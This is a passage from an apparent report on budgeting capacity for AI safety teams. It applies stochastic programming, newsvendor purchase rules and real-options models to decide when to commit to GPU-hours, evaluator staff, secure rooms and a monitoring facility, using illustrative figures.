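Pay works differently, because hiring early doesn't fix the price. Suppose an evaluator earns an illustrative $200,000 and salaries are rising 10% a year. A team that hires the evaluator a year before it has work for them pays $200,000 for that year and $220,000 for the next. A team that waited would also pay $220,000 in the second year. Only a multi-year pay agreement would lock in a salary. The reason to hire early is that recruiting and training take time, which λ doesn't capture.

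No public index tracks the pay of AI evaluators as closely as several indexes track GPU rents. An organisation's own recent offers, including those that candidates turned down, are probably the best evidence for g. For security engineers, salaries at cloud companies and banks are a reasonable guide, since those employers hire the same people.

Buildings fit the formula well, because a builder can agree a price now. Suppose, for illustration, that a hardened room costs $1.5 million today, building costs rise 12% a year, and the organisation could delay the work for two years. At a discount rate of 8%, λ = (1.12 / 1.08)² = 1.075, so waiting adds about $113,000 in today's money, much less than the cost of a room that turns out not to be needed. General construction indexes are a weak guide to g, because much of the money goes on shielding, power and cooling equipment. Two quotes for the same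 design from different dates would be better.

### Prices for the worked example

The prices in the worked example are illustrative. A GPU-hour for use next year costs $2.50 if the team commits now, which is between the one-year contract price in March 2026 and the index of completed rentals in October. In the rising case, the same hour costs $3.78 in a year. At an 8% discount rate, this is $3.50 in today's money, so λ = 3.50 / 2.50 = 1.4. In the falling case, it costs $2.16 in a year, which is $2.00 in today's money, so λ = 0.8.

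The rising case needs a price increase of 51%, which is high but has happened. Customers renewing one-year H100 contracts faced increases of 50% to 70%, according to the Indian cloud provider Neysa in Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*. Many of Neysa's customers now sign for at least three years to protect themselves. The falling case needs a drop of 14%, less than half the fall in H100 contract prices between early 2024 and early 2025. Buyers who sign long contracts before such a drop can regret it. Some AI startups that overcommitted are quietly trying to rent out servers they don't need, brokers told The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The sellers' forecasts of 10% to 20% would put λ between 1.02 and 1.11.

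Over a single year the discount rate matters much less than the price forecast. In the rising case, λ is 1.44 at a discount rate of 5% and 1.31 at 15%. Contract terms matter about as much as the discount rate. SemiAnalysis assumes in its contract prices that the customer pays about 25% up front. If the team pays $0.625 now and the remaining $1.875 in a year, its $2.50 hour costs $2.36 in today's money, and buying later costs 1.48 times as much.

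A planner who thinks the two cases equally likely gets an average λ of 1.1. That average is safe to use only if prices and need move independently, and they may not, because an AI boom could bring more models to test and higher rents in the same year. In the demand scenarios, the team has a 50% chance of needing a second 100,000 GPU-hours. If prices are independent of need, the expected cost of buying those hours later is 0.5 × 100,000 × $2.75 = $137,500. If rents rise in exactly the years when the team needs the hours, the expected cost is 0.5 × 100,000 × $3.50 = $175,000, and the right λ for those hours is 1.4.

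## Sizing the first commitment with a two-stage model

The testing team must commit to a number of GPU-hours for next year before it knows how many it will need. An hour costs $2.50 if bought today. If rents rise, the same hour bought late costs $3.50 in today's money. The team will need 100,000 hours with probability 0.5, 200,000 with probability 0.3 and 400,000 with probability 0.2.

Kesselheim's *Stochastic Set Cover* (2020) compares this kind of problem to buying a cheap plane ticket early for a trip that may fall through. A capacity buyer makes that choice separately for each hour of capacity, and the first hours bought are much more likely to be useful than the last.

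### The purchase rule

Let x be the number of hours the team buys now at price c. Later it learns its need, D. If D is larger than x, the team buys the missing hours at λc each. If D is smaller, it recovers s for each idle hour, for example by subletting. With all later amounts in today's money, the expected cost of buying x hours is

C(x) = c·x + λc·E[max(D − x, 0)] − s·E[max(x − D, 0)]

where E[…] is the expected value over the scenarios.

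The best x comes from looking at one more hour. It costs c. With probability p = P(D > x) the team turns out to need it and saves λc. Otherwise the hour sits idle and returns s. The hour is worth buying if

p·λc + (1 − p)·s > c, or p > (c − s) / (λc − s)

P(D > x) never rises as x grows, so the team keeps buying until that probability is at or below (c − s)/(λc − s). If idle hours return nothing, the threshold is 1/λ.

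At λ = 1.4 the threshold is 0.71, so the team should buy an hour only if it has at least a 71% chance of needing it. With no resale, buying more than the median need as insurance against the worst case makes sense only if the late price is at least double today's.

If λ is at most 1 and late supply is certain, the team should buy nothing now, because an early hour costs c and can never save more than c. In the falling case from the price estimates (λ = 0.8), buying everything later costs 190,000 × $2.00 = $380,000 on average, while buying 100,000 hours now and the rest later costs $430,000.

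Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a street vendor must decide each morning how many papers to buy, and leftovers are scrap or go back to the wholesaler at a loss. A University of Iowa lecture also calls it the Christmas tree problem. The version in Shapiro (2009), *Stochastic Programming*, is closest to capacity planning because a vendor who runs short places a second order at a higher price b instead of losing the sale. The best order covers demand with probability (b − c)/(b + h), where h is the cost of holding an unsold unit. Setting b = λc and h = −s gives the rule above.

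Shapiro adds that treating the probabilities as known makes sense when the same order repeats and past sales reveal them, but a safety team has no such record.

### The best purchase in the example

The team will need at least 100,000 hours in all three scenarios, so P(D > x) = 1 for every x below 100,000, which is above the 0.71 threshold. It will need the next 100,000 only if testing requirements become stricter, which has a probability of 0.5. Hour 100,001 costs $2.50 and saves 0.5 × $3.50 = $1.75 on average, so the team commits to 100,000 hours.

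| Hours bought now | Cost if need is 100,000 | Cost if need is 200,000 | Cost if need is 400,000 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $350,000 | $700,000 | $1,400,000 | $665,000 |
| 100,000 | $250,000 | $600,000 | $1,300,000 | $565,000 |
| 190,000 (the mean) | $475,000 | $510,000 | $1,210,000 | $632,500 |
| 200,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,200,000 | $640,000 |
| 400,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

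Each hour bought now, up to 100,000, lowers the expected cost by $1.00, so buying 100,000 hours saves an expected $100,000 compared with waiting. Each hour from there to 200,000 raises the expected cost by $0.75, and each hour beyond that raises it by $1.80. When the list of scenarios is finite, the expected cost is always made up of straight lines, as Shapiro shows, and it bends only at the scenario amounts. The planner therefore only needs to compare zero with the three scenario amounts.

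The answer isn't very sensitive to the late price.

| λ | Late price in today's money | Buy until P(D > x) is at most | Best purchase now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $2.00 | (never buy early) | 0 |
| 1.1 | $2.75 | 0.91 | 100,000 |
| 1.4 | $3.50 | 0.71 | 100,000 |
| 2 | $5.00 | 0.50 | 100,000 or 200,000 |
| 3 | $7.50 | 0.33 | 200,000 |
| 5 | $12.50 | 0.20 | 200,000 or 400,000 |

The purchase moves to 200,000 hours only when the late price passes $5.00 in today's money, because an early hour costs 0.5 × $5.00. At a discount rate of 8%, rents would have to rise 116% in a year to reach that price. H100 contract prices rose about that fast over the winter of 2025–26, but the pace didn't last. So the team only needs to judge whether rents will roughly double.

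Resale can also change the answer. If the team could sublet idle hours for $1.50 each, the threshold would fall to (2.50 − 1.50)/(3.50 − 1.50) = 0.5, and 200,000 hours would cost the same on average as 100,000. At a higher resale price, the larger purchase would cost less on average. The right value for the resale price s is what the team could get if testing stays light, when other renters may be subletting too, rather than the average rent.

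For a hardened room, s can be negative. Suppose a room costs $1.5 million now and $4.5 million in a rush (λ = 3), and the lease requires $300,000 of restoration if the room goes unused. The threshold rises from 0.33 to (1.5 + 0.3)/(4.5 + 0.3) = 0.375.

In the example, an hour in March is interchangeable with an hour in November. A team whose tests cluster before releases can apply the same rule to its busiest weeks, with D as the number of GPUs needed at once.

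### What planning with scenarios is worth

According to the lecture notes *IE 495*, people normally guess a reasonable value for each unknown. A team that plans on its mean need of 190,000 hours buys them all now, because hours cost more later. Its expected cost is $632,500, which is $67,500 more than the best plan's. This difference is the value of the stochastic solution, the amount the team expects to save by planning with the whole list of scenarios instead of their average.

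The gain from planning with scenarios depends on the numbers. If the late price were $5.00, buying the mean would cost 475,000 + 5.00 × 45,000 = $700,000, the same as the best plan, so there would be no gain.

A team that knew its need in advance would buy exactly that amount at $2.50 an hour, for an expected cost of 190,000 × $2.50 = $475,000. Shapiro describes this calculation as relaxing the problem so that each scenario has its own first purchase. The value of perfect information is the $90,000 difference between this cost and that of the best plan without a forecast. It equals the expected cost of the $1.00 premium on late hours, which the team would otherwise pay on 100,000 hours with probability 0.3 and on 300,000 hours with probability 0.2.

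No forecast can be worth more than this to the team, so the team should refuse a consultant who charges $120,000 for one. A partial forecast can be worth a good share of that amount. Suppose the team could learn today whether stricter testing is coming, but not whether it will cover internal models. If it isn't coming, the team buys 100,000 hours for $250,000. If it is, the team buys 200,000 hours and has a 0.4 probability of needing 200,000 more, for an expected cost of $780,000. The average of the two is $515,000, so this forecast is worth $50,000. Either forecast has its full value only if it arrives while the team can still buy at $2.50 an hour.

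### The worst case

The plan with the lowest expected cost can still go badly. If the team buys 100,000 hours and then needs 400,000, it pays $1.3 million, which some organisations couldn't find mid-year. Swamy and Shmoys (2006), in *Approximation Algorithms for 2-Stage Stochastic Optimization Problems*, name this as a limit of the basic model and mention research that caps the cost of each scenario. With a cap of $1.2 million, the team would have to buy 200,000 hours now. This would raise its expected cost by $75,000 and lower its worst-case cost by $100,000. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the organisation would lose by running out of money, which the model doesn't include.

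### When prices rise with need

So far every late hour has cost the same in all three scenarios, but prices and need may rise together. The textbook chapter *Decision making Under Uncertainty and Stochastic Programs* describes a manager who stocks up on raw material. The purchase looks wise if demand and the material's price both jump, but it leaves the manager with unwanted material if both collapse.

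Suppose the late price, in today's money, is $2.50 if the team needs 100,000 hours, $3.00 if it needs 200,000 and $9.00 if it needs 400,000. The mean price is 0.5 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 3.00 + 0.2 × 9.00 = $3.95. This is below $5.00, so a planner who uses only the mean would buy 100,000 hours.

The better calculation gives each scenario its own late price, which the two-stage model allows. With no resale, an extra hour is worth buying if

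Σ pₖqₖ > c, summed over the scenarios k in which D > x

where pₖ is the probability of scenario k and qₖ is the late price in it. For an hour between 100,000 and 200,000, the sum is 0.3 × 3.00 + 0.2 × 9.00 = $2.70, which is more than $2.50, so the team should buy it. Beyond 200,000 the sum is only 0.2 × 9.00 = $1.80. The best purchase is therefore 200,000 hours, at an expected cost of $860,000, compared with $880,000 for 100,000 hours.

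The $20,000 difference is small, but a planner who uses the mean price also underestimates the budget. At $3.95 an hour, the average cost of buying 100,000 hours comes out at $605,500, which is $274,500 too low. The team should expect to pay a late price of $5.40 an hour for hours above 100,000, the average over the two scenarios in which it would buy them.

Prices and need can also move in opposite directions. For example, a company might postpone releases when rents are high and so have fewer models to test. If the prices in the example are reversed, with $9.00 in the 100,000-hour scenario and $2.50 in the 400,000-hour one, the mean price rises to $5.90, and a planner using that mean would commit to 200,000 hours. But each hour committed above 100,000 now saves only 0.3 × 3.00 + 0.2 × 2.50 = $1.40 on average, so 100,000 is the best commitment, and choosing 200,000 would add $110,000 to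 the expected cost. A planner who can't forecast prices well should at least judge whether need is likely to be high when prices are high.

### When late supply may fail

The rule assumes that the team can always buy late if it pays enough, which was not true in early 2026. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no late hours are available, and that each missing hour then costs the team $15. The $15 is illustrative, but a planner can estimate a similar figure from the cost of a delay. For example, if a one-week delay costs the company $300,000 and testing one model takes 20,000 GPU-hours, each missing hour costs $15.

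The effective late cost per hour is then

0.7 × $3.50 + 0.3 × $15 = $6.95

This is between $5.00 and $12.50, so the best purchase is 200,000 hours. Its expected cost is $778,000, compared with $875,500 for buying 100,000 hours.

In this example, the risk of supply failure matters more than the price forecast. The late price would have to rise from $3.50 to $5.00 to change the purchase, but a 13% chance of failure is enough to change it. If prices are falling (λ = 0.8), the team should buy nothing early when supply is certain, but a 4% chance of failure makes the first 100,000 hours worth buying now.

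Shortages, like high prices, are more likely when many companies need capacity at once. Suppose late supply never fails if testing stays light but fails 60% of the time if testing becomes stricter. The overall chance of failure is still 30%, but each hour the team needs late would cost 0.4 × $3.50 + 0.6 × $15 = $10.40 on average. The best purchase is still 200,000 hours, and its advantage over 100,000 hours grows from $97,500 to $270,000. The planner should therefore estimate how likely late supply is to fail in a year when the team needs it.

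A single cost per missing hour is a simplification. A team that is 500 hours short may delay its release by as much as one that is 20,000 hours short. The shortfall cost is then closer to a lump sum. The planner can still compare purchases by adding up the cost in each scenario, as in the table, but the threshold rule no longer applies.

### Several resources at once

A real safety team buys several things together, and one budget pays for all of them. The two-stage model becomes a linear programme, which means choosing quantities to minimise a sum of costs subject to limits that are also sums. Shapiro gives the general form. For safety capacity it can look like this, with i standing for a resource (GPU-hours, evaluators' hours, log storage) and k for a scenario:

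minimise Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ + Σₖ pₖ Σᵢ (qᵢₖyᵢₖ + bᵢₖuᵢₖ − sᵢₖzᵢₖ)

subject to, for every i and k:

- xᵢ + yᵢₖ + uᵢₖ − zᵢₖ = Dᵢₖ
- yᵢₖ ≤ Lᵢₖ
- all quantities at least zero

The team chooses xᵢ now. After it learns the scenario, it buys yᵢₖ more at the late price qᵢₖ, leaves a need of uᵢₖ unmet at a shortfall cost of bᵢₖ per unit, and recovers sᵢₖ on each of zᵢₖ idle units. Lᵢₖ is the most it can get in time, which is zero for anything whose lead time is longer than the team's warning. The model makes sense as long as the team recovers less on an idle unit than it pays for a late one.

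The model can handle both complications without new mathematics. Linked prices enter as different values of qᵢₖ in different scenarios. To allow for failed supply, the planner splits each scenario in two, one with plenty of late hours and one with none, which turns three scenarios into six.

Without a shared budget or another link between the resources, the team can apply the earlier rule to each purchase separately. Suppose each evaluation takes 400 staff hours, so the team needs 8,000, 10,000 or 16,000 hours in the three scenarios. Staff cost $100 an hour if the team hires now, and contractors cost $240 an hour later. With λ = 2.4, the threshold is 0.42, and the best choice is to commit to 10,000 hours now, or five evaluators working 2,000 hours each. Adding 100,000 GPU-hours brings the early purchases to $1.25 million.

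Now suppose the budget for early commitments is $1.15 million. Each dollar spent on GPU-hours saves $1.40 later, because the team is certain to need them. Each dollar spent on the fifth evaluator saves an average of only $1.20, because there is an even chance that four are enough. The team should therefore keep the full GPU order and hire the fifth evaluator half-time. This raises its expected cost by $20,000, compared with $40,000 for an equal cut to the GPU order.

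Some purchases, such as a secure room, can't be made in part, so their x must be 0 or 1, as in Shapiro's example of a manufacturer deciding which plants to open. This restriction makes large models harder to solve, but it adds little difficulty for a team with three scenarios and a few rooms.

The closest published application is to ordinary GPU data centres. *CAPLAI* (Nie, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a stochastic model to decide when a data centre should buy and retire GPU servers and upgrade its cooling. The model minimises the expected cost of servers, electricity, maintenance and carbon emissions, minus the resale value of old servers. A cap on electrical power limits all the purchases jointly, much as the budget does above. Language models write the scenarios, such as demand doubling each year while a new chip cuts the resale value of old ones by 40%. A review step corrects errors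 before the scenarios go into the model.

On data from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, the method fitted up to 36% more computing capacity within the same power limit than a conventional rule that replaces servers at fixed thresholds, and it cut operating costs by up to 32%. These are best-case gains over a simple rule, so a safety team shouldn't expect the same. Nie and colleagues also require the data centre to meet its demand in every period, so their model leaves out a safety team's main trade-off, which is between the cost of a shortfall and the cost of idle servers.

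### Too many scenarios to list

Three scenarios are easy to list, but ten unknowns that can each take three values independently produce 59,049 scenarios, and twenty produce about 3.5 billion. The linear programme grows in proportion to the number of scenarios because its constraints repeat for each one, as the NEOS Guide explains.

A common remedy, called the sample average approximation, is to draw scenarios at random, treat the sample as the full list, and solve the smaller problem. Swamy and Shmoys report that it works well in practice, and they proved that for a broad class of linear two-stage problems, a manageable sample gives a nearly optimal first purchase with high probability. The sample can miss rare disasters, but they found that scenarios too rare to show up in it have little effect on the best first purchase, even when they add a lot to the expected cost.

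That reassurance weakens as late action gets more expensive, because the necessary sample grows with λ, the largest ratio of late cost to early cost. For some problems, any method needs at least about λ/ρ sampled scenarios to come within a factor ρ of the best cost. If a missing hour costs 500 times as much as one bought early, a sample of 50 scenarios is likely to miss a 1-in-200 event that should have changed the purchase. A planner with very high shortfall costs should add the rare scenarios by hand, with their probabilities.

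### Inflation factors and shared assets

In the early 2000s, computer scientists studied the related question of which items to buy early from a long list, such as network links or warehouse sites, when every item's price later rises by the same factor. *Approximation algorithms for combinatorial optimization under uncertainty* (Minkoff, 2003) describes this as a choice between planning ahead with limited information and paying extra to wait and see. *On the costs and benefits of procrastination* (Immorlica, Karger and colleagues, 2004) develops the idea for cases where each need arises independently of the others.

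Work in this field usually assumes that λ is above 1. *Two Stage Optimization with Recourse and Revocation* (2016), for example, assumes that infrastructure will inevitably cost more later. The assumption is reasonable for a rushed building project, but it isn't safe for GPU rents, which fell through 2024.

For one item that serves one need, the model gives the purchase rule again. Buying now costs c and waiting costs p·λc on average, so the buyer should buy now if p, the chance of needing the item, is at least 1/λ. The two choices cost the same on average when p is exactly 1/λ. Swamy and Shmoys use a version for a list of items. If the chance that any need at all arises is below 1/λ, the buyer should buy nothing early, because early spending can save at most λ times its own cost, and only when a need arises. An organisation that sees a 20% chance of ever needing a secure room, and thinks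 a rushed one would cost three times as much, can wait, provided it could build one in a rush.

Checking items one at a time can give the wrong answer when several users can share an asset. Suppose three projects each have a 20% chance of needing a secure room next year, independently of each other, and one room could serve all three. A room costs $1.5 million now and $4.5 million later, so λ = 3 and the threshold is 33%. No project passes the test alone, so if each project's manager decides separately, nobody builds the room. But the chance that at least one project needs it is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. The organisation should build now, because waiting costs 0.488 × $4.5 million = $2.2 million on average, compared with $1.5 million now.

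A planner can do this sum by hand for three projects and one room. With ten teams in different cities, each served by the nearest room, there are 1,024 possible combinations of teams and many possible sets of rooms. *Boosted sampling* (Gupta, Pál and colleagues, 2004) proposes a simple method for such cases.

1. Draw about λ scenarios at random. With λ = 3, the planner makes three draws, which might be "teams 2 and 5", "team 5" and "teams 5, 8 and 9".
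2. Find a cheap set of rooms that serves everyone who appeared in any draw, here teams 2, 5, 8 and 9, and build those rooms now.
3. When the real need becomes known, add whatever is missing at the late price.

Drawing λ scenarios accounts for the late price. A scenario with probability p appears λp times on average in the sample, and its late purchases also have a weight of λp in the expected cost. The sample therefore gives each scenario roughly the right weight. The planner only needs a way to draw scenarios, not a full list of them or their probabilities.

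Kesselheim (2020), in *Stochastic Steiner Tree*, proves a guarantee for one problem of this type, building the cheapest network that connects an uncertain set of places to a hub. On average the method costs at most four times as much as the best possible plan. The argument for the early purchases is short. Suppose the best plan buys the set E₀ now and adds the set E_S in scenario S. Its expected cost is

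Z = c(E₀) + λ·E[c(E_S)]

The set E₀ plus the additions for all λ sampled scenarios serves everyone in the sample and costs at most Z = c(E₀) + λ·E[c(E_S)] on average. The cheapest network that serves the sample therefore also costs at most Z on average. Finding that network takes too long for large problems, but a fast method finds one that costs at most twice as much, so the early spending is at most 2Z on average.

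The proof bounds the cost of the late purchases by treating the real scenario as one more draw. All λ + 1 draws come from the same distribution, so the real one accounts on average for at most 1/(λ + 1) of the cost of connecting them all. Multiplied by the late price, this share is also at most 2Z.

*A survey on combinatorial optimization* (Le, 2024) gives the general result that the expected cost is at most α + β times the best if three conditions hold. First, when the need is known, a quick method must find a solution that costs at most α times as much as the cheapest one. Second, adding new users to that solution must never cost more than β times their fair share of the total. Third, combining the purchases that serve two groups must serve both groups, which is true of rooms but not of GPU-hours that one group uses up.

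Other assumptions limit the method for a safety planner. Within each scenario, every item must become more expensive by the same factor, though that factor may differ between scenarios. The worked prices break this condition, with λ = 1.4 for GPU-hours and 1.075 for a building that can wait two years, so a planner should apply the method to one kind of asset at a time. The need must also not depend on what the organisation buys first, but a new evaluation room might encourage a company to test more models. The method also ignores resale and assumes that late purchases are always possible.

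The guarantee compares the cost with that of the best plan a buyer could make without knowing the future, not with the cost under perfect foresight. Kesselheim shows why with an item that costs $1 now or $100 later and has a 1% chance of being needed. Buying now and waiting both cost $1 on average. A buyer with perfect foresight would buy only when the item was going to be needed and pay one cent on average, and no method could guarantee a cost close to that.

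A factor-of-four guarantee is also too loose to be much help in setting a budget. Boosted sampling does badly on the team's GPU purchase, where the planner could list every scenario anyway. Since λ is 1.4, the method rounds down to a single draw, and the team buys 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000 hours depending on which scenario it draws. The expected cost is 0.5 × $565,000 + 0.3 × $640,000 + 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $674,500, which is $9,500 more than buying nothing. The method is useful when there are too many combinations to list and the asset is shared.

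Swamy and Shmoys offer another approach for when prices rise by different amounts for different items. The planner first solves the linear programme as if rooms came in fractions. This fractional plan covers at least half of each need either with early purchases or with late ones. The planner buys whole rooms now for the needs that early purchases cover at least half, and leaves the other needs until later. Doubling the fractions covers each need fully, so the final cost is at most twice that of the fractional plan, multiplied by the factor lost in rounding to whole rooms. The method allows a different λ for every item in every scenario, which suits a purchase that mixes shielding, generators and log storage.

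## Deciding whether to wait with a real-options model

The two-stage purchase rule works well for next year's GPU-hours, which a team can't use this year. A building is a harder case because it is useful from the day it opens, lasts for many years, and may turn out to be worth less than it cost. A buyer who waits goes without the building for a while but can still drop the project if the need fades.

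### A monitoring facility

Suppose a company is considering building a monitoring facility, a staffed room where people watch its AI systems for failures and misuse. The facility costs $1.6 million, which the company could not recover. At today's level of need, it would prevent $200,000 of losses a year. Next year the need will change permanently, and the facility would then prevent either $300,000 or $100,000 a year, with equal probability. The company discounts at 10% a year. These figures are illustrative and come from Dixit and Pindyck's example of a widget factory, with the dollar amounts multiplied by 1,000.

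If the company builds now, it prevents $200,000 of losses immediately and an average of $200,000 in every later year. At a 10% discount rate, the savings in later years are worth $2 million today. The facility is therefore worth $2.2 million, a net gain of $600,000 after the cost of building it. Business schools usually teach that a positive net gain is reason enough to build.

If the company waits a year, it loses the first $200,000 but builds only if the need rises. Preventing $300,000 of losses a year from next year on is worth $3 million today, and paying $1.6 million next year costs $1.455 million today. The company has a 50% chance of gaining the difference, so waiting is worth $773,000.

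Waiting is better by $173,000, which is the value of the option to wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) works through the same example at half the scale and counts the lost option as a cost of building now. A company that builds now gives up its right to build later, which is worth $773,000 in our example. The full cost of building now is therefore $2.373 million, for a facility worth $2.2 million.

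The case for waiting doesn't depend on the company disliking risk. Pindyck shows that a firm that could insure itself against a fall in demand would still wait, because the insurance doesn't change the average outcome. But with the other figures unchanged, the company should build now if the chance of high need is above 88%.

### How fast the building cost has to rise

The calculation assumed that the facility will cost $1.6 million next year too. In today's money that is a falling price, with an inflation factor λ of 1/1.10 = 0.91. For any other λ, waiting is worth

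0.5 × ($3 million − λ × $1.6 million)

This equals the $600,000 from building now when λ = 1.125. For λ to reach 1.125 at a 10% discount rate, the builder's price would have to rise by about 24% in the year (1.125 × 1.10 = 1.2375). If it rose by 12%, the figure used earlier for a hardened room, waiting would still be worth $85,000 more than building now.

A discount for signing today has the same effect as a price rise. If next year's price will be $1.6 million, the company should accept any discount of more than $173,000, or about 11%, off today's price.

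### Why the size of the high-need case drops out

In this example, a worse danger doesn't give the company a reason to build sooner. If the high-need case is $3 million a year instead of $300,000, building now gains $14.1 million and waiting gains $14.273 million, so waiting is still better by $173,000. Both plans give the company a working facility from next year on if the need turns out to be high, so the facility's value from then on cancels out of the comparison.

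Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) derives the general rule that an investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the commitment will look like a mistake next year, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

For the facility, the cost of delay is the $200,000 of first-year losses minus the $145,000 saved by paying a year later, or about $55,000. The mistake would be to pay $1.6 million now for a facility worth $1.1 million next year. That is a loss of $500,000, or $455,000 in today's money, and at a probability of 0.5 the expected loss is $227,000. Subtracting the $55,000 gives the same $173,000 as before, allowing for rounding.

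Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, traces the name of this result to the 1983 version of Bernanke's paper. The name can mislead a safety planner, because "bad news" means news that is bad for the investment, which here is news that AI systems are causing little trouble and the facility has little to do.

The choice between building now and waiting depends heavily on the low-need case. If the facility would prevent $140,000 of losses a year in that case instead of $100,000, building now would be better than waiting by $27,000.

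Maoz extends the principle to a project whose yearly profit moves up or down one step at a time, without end. Changes to profits above the level at which the firm would invest do not affect that level. For example, a law capping the company's losses in the most severe outcomes would make the facility worth less. But if the cap applied only at levels of need where the company would already have built, the company would build at the same point as before.

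### Whether the news will arrive

Waiting a year is useful only if the company learns something in that time. Otherwise, the company just loses the $55,000. Bernanke points out that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if it is unlikely to fall soon.

The news also has to be fairly reliable. Suppose that next year the company gets a report that correctly identifies the level of need with probability q, and then learns nothing more. If it builds only when the report indicates high need, waiting is worth $1,000,000 × q − $227,000. That is more than $600,000 only if q is above 0.83, so a report that is right three times out of four isn't worth waiting for.

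Bernanke describes the investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, with one marble added after each observation. If the urn holds two of each colour, adding a white marble raises the investor's estimated chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%. If it holds fifty of each, adding a white marble raises the estimate only to 50.5%. Waiting is therefore worth most to a planner who knows little now and expects to learn quickly. A company waiting for a regulator to publish a final rule is probably in that position, but a company waiting for a general sense of where AI is heading probably isn't, since next year's evidence may be as ambiguous as this year's.

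### When building takes a year

The high-need case did not affect the decision because the company could have a facility on the day it discovered the need. Now suppose that building takes a year and the company pays when it orders. A facility ordered now opens next year. If the company waits until next year to order, the facility opens the year after, and if the need is high, the company goes a year without protection.

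If the high-need figure is H a year, ordering now is worth 5H + $500,000 − $1,600,000, and waiting is worth 4.545H − $727,000. Ordering now is better when H exceeds $820,000.

| High-need case, losses prevented per year | Advantage of committing now, instant building | Advantage of committing now, one-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | −$173,000 | −$236,000 |
| $600,000 | −$173,000 | −$100,000 |
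| $820,000 | −$173,000 | about 0 |
| $1,200,000 | −$173,000 | +$173,000 |

With a high-need case of only $300,000, the lead time makes waiting more attractive. An order placed now no longer prevents this year's $200,000 of losses, so the company gives up less by delaying. The price would have to rise by about 32%, rather than 24%, to justify ordering now. A long lead time is a reason to order early only when the need could become large before a late order arrives.

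The less likely high need is, the more severe it must be to justify ordering now. If the chance of high need is 10% instead of 50%, the high-need case must exceed $6.1 million a year before ordering now is better. A two-year lead time also raises the break-even point, from $820,000 to about $1.01 million at a 50% chance, because the company pays in full now for protection that starts later.

Lead time also reduces the value of waiting. With the original figures, a company gains $773,000 by waiting if it can build instantly, but $636,000 if building takes a year. It should be willing to pay up to $136,000 to remove the delay, for example with a finished shell that workers can fit out at once.

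Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange published an influential model of this effect in 1996. The usual result is that uncertainty makes firms invest later, but in their model more uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner if the lead time is long enough, because a firm that waits may miss the good years while it builds. The firm in their model can also undo its investment, which limits its losses in the bad years. The company with the monitoring facility can't do that, so the reversal is less likely in its case.

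Later work narrowed the conditions under which uncertainty encourages investment. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* modifies the 1996 model so that it has an exact solution. In the modified model, uncertainty always discourages investment when the lead time is short, but when it is long, a little uncertainty encourages investment and a lot discourages it. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that longer lead times and greater uncertainty normally raise the value a project must reach before a firm should invest, but that this changes if the firm can reverse enough of the project or if the project's value is growing fast enough.

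These effects may also be small. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) modelled an electricity company that adds power plants as demand grows. More uncertainty made the company build later and bigger when a plant took one year to build, but slightly earlier and smaller when it took eight. The overall effect of uncertainty was also far smaller with the eight-year build time. In the 2002 version of the model, multiplying uncertainty by five moved the point at which the company invests by only about 1%.

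### A rule for capacity that grows

A monitoring facility is a single yes-or-no purchase, but an organisation can add some capacity bit by bit, such as secure racks of AI chips. For capacity of this kind, Aid, Federico and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty*, derived a rule that a planner can apply directly. Committed capacity, meaning everything installed or on order, should never fall below the best forecast of need at the end of the lead time, minus two corrections. The first allows for paying now for capacity that only becomes useful later. The second is a margin of caution, because need may fall and the buyer can't return the capacity.

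When need grows by a steady amount with random ups and downs, the rule is

committed capacity ≥ D + μh − (√(μ² + 2rσ²) − μ) / (2r) − discounting correction

where D is today's need, μ is its average yearly growth, h is the lead time in years, σ is the standard deviation of its yearly change and r is the discount rate. As an illustration, take an organisation that needs 100 secure racks today. It expects to need 40 more each year, give or take 30, and it discounts at 10%. Leaving out the discounting correction, the rule gives these amounts.

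| Growth per year | Standard deviation | Committed racks, no lead time | Committed racks, two-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 89 | 169 |
| 20 | 30 | 80 | 120 |
| 40 | 60 | 59 | 139 |

With no lead time, the organisation should hold slightly less than it needs today. With a two-year lead time, it should already have 69 racks more than today's need installed or on order. The table also shows that a planner should pay more attention to estimating volatility when the lead time is short, and to estimating the trend when it is long. With no lead time, getting the volatility wrong by a factor of two changes the answer by 30 racks, while getting the trend wrong by the same factor changes it by 9. With a two-year lead time, the volatility error still changes the answer by 30 racks, but the trend error changes it by 49. Aid and colleagues reach the same conclusion for power stations.

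They also model need that drifts back towards a long-run level after each disturbance. If the lead time is long compared with the time need takes to return, the planner can almost ignore today's need and commit to the long-run level, less the corrections. For example, a company might want a bigger secure room just after a security scare. If the room takes two years and the scare will pass in one, the scare should have little effect on the size the company chooses.

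One weakness of the rule for safety work is that it minimises the squared gap between capacity and need, so it treats ten missing racks as no worse than ten idle ones. An organisation that would be harmed more by a shortfall than by idle capacity should commit to more than the formula gives.

Long lead times for other goods can limit what a safety buyer is able to order. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models the building of power plants for data centres, using figures from Texas. New gas turbines now take five to seven years to arrive. In the model, a revenue-maximising investor may stop building while demand is still growing, partly because each new plant lowers the price its existing plants earn. In the grid region covering 13 eastern and midwestern states, forecast demand for 2028–29 rose by about 2 gigawatts, but an auction in July 2026 attracted only about half a gigawatt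 of new supply. A company that plans to build a secure data centre in 2029 shouldn't assume that power will be available when it is ready to order.

### When value and cost keep changing

In the facility example, all the uncertainty disappears after one year, but in reality the value of a facility and the cost of building it keep changing. McDonald and Siegel's 1986 model handles this case. Let V be today's value of all the losses a facility would prevent if it opened now, and F the cost of building it now. Both change at random around a steady trend, as share prices do in standard finance models. The company can build at any time and can wait forever.

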